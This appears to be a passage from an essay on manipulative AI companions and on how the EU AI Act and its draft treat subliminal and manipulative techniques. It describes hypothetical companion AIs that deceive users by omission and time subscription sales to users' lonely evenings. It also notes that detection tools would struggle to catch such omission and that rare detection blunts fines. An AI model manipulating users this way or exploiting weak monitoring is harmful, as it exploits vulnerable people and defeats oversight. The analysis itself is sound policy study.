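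DISARM could highlight very little in the subtler methods of an all-knowing companion. Suppose the companion mentions the scan that found its user's tumour but leaves out the free app that would also have reminded her about it. Every phrase in the message is true and relevant, and the manipulation is in the omission. A warning system could catch this only if it also had information about the app and could work out why it mattered to her. That would require something close to a second companion, preferably from a different company.

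### The law

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which prohibited "subliminal techniques" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if they impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision, led to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and caused or were likely to cause significant harm. The draft separately banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

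The companion that sells a subscription to a customer on an evening when she is lonely might not violate the first ban. She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made, but she loses only the price of a subscription, which a court might not consider significant harm. A regulator might have a stronger case if it added up the losses of millions of customers, since the ban's wording also includes harm to groups.

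Franklin and colleagues complain that the draft left its main terms undefined. For example, it mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining them. They would replace the term with "psychological traits", to include characteristics such as suggestibility, which an AI could infer from people's data and use against them.

They also object that the ban covered only people's behaviour and not their preferences. A system could change what somebody wants, and the harmful decision might follow years later, when it would be hard to connect the two. Hibbard's companion, which has years to work on its users, could do this. But banning AI from distorting people's preferences requires a standard for what those preferences should have been, and regulators would have as much trouble setting one as engineers do.

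Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which would include any influence whose workings the person is unlikely to notice. That would certainly cover the Omniscience AI, but also a great deal of ordinary advertising and design. Distinguishing between them would depend almost entirely on the further tests of whether the influence distorts people's choices and causes harm.

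The version that became law in 2024 keeps the first ban in nearly the same words. The second ban no longer mentions personality traits and covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A lawyer could try to argue that loneliness is a social situation, but that would be harder to argue for low self-esteem, which made people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment more likely to follow harmful financial advice.

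Enforcing even a well-worded ban requires evidence. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement. That test is little use when a company tailors a message to a particular person and moment. A company that shows every customer something different may also be unable to monitor all of it or recover it later for a court.

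A fine works like the penalty for detection in the subscription example, so even a large one won't stop the companion from waiting for lonely evenings if it is very unlikely to be caught.
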